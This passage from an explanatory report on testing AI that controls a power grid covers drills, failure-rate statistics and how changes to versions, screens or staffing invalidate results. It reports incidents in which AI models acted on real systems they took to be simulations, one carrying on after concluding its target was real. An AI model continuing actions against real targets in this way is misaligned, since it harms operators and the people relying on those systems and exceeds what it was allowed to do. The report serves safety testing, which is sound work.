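| Participants mistake real events for part of the test | The models treated real systems as simulated | Treat any alarm as real unless the controller confirms otherwise |

The last hazard gets worse as exercises become more realistic. Test environments for AI often contain realistic details, so a realistic target gave the models little reason to stop. Likewise, an operator told to expect strange readings may ignore one caused by a real fault.

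Live tests should begin where a mistake would do little harm. The grid company could start with one small wind farm on a calm day, with a local technician ready to take over. If the farm's output stops following the AI when it should, the company can add more farms in later tests.

### How a change can invalidate a result

An exercise tests one version of the AI with particular screens and a particular number of staff. If any of these changes, the earlier result may no longer apply.

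The three models in Anthropic's incidents behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 carried on even after concluding that it had reached a real system. Mythos 5 considered that possibility, then wrongly decided that it was still in a simulation. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, though Anthropic says it should have stopped sooner. The incidents were not a controlled comparison, so the differences may partly reflect the situations. Even so, anyone who had seen only the research model's behaviour would have wrongly expected Opus 4.7 to stop.

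An improved AI can make a fault harder to notice. In the grid company's exercise, the AI responds to a frozen reading by raising wind output, which may help alert the operators. A newer version might hold the output steady instead. This would usually be safer, but if the wind strengthened elsewhere and increased the flow on the line, the operators would have one less clue that the reading was frozen. The detection time measured with the older version would then underestimate how long they take to notice the fault.

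A new interface can slow people down by moving a warning to another screen or adding a confirmation box to the off switch. Staffing affects which tasks can overlap. With three operators, one can telephone the manager while another reduces the wind farms' output. If the company cuts the night shift to two and one is dealing with another alarm, the other has to do both jobs in turn.

After a major change, the count of successful drills should start again from zero. If the supplier updates the AI every month and the company runs ten drills a month, it can never show that any one version's failure rate is below 26 per cent. Engineers can sometimes justify keeping older results, for example by replaying recorded faults through both versions overnight and then using crews to test the faults on which the versions behave differently. Replays cannot reveal the effect of a new screen or a smaller crew,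 so those changes need fresh exercises with people.

The company should record the AI version, screen layout and staffing with every result. If the AI runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier could change it without anyone in the control room knowing. The contract should require advance notice of each update, so the company has time to test the new version before giving it control.
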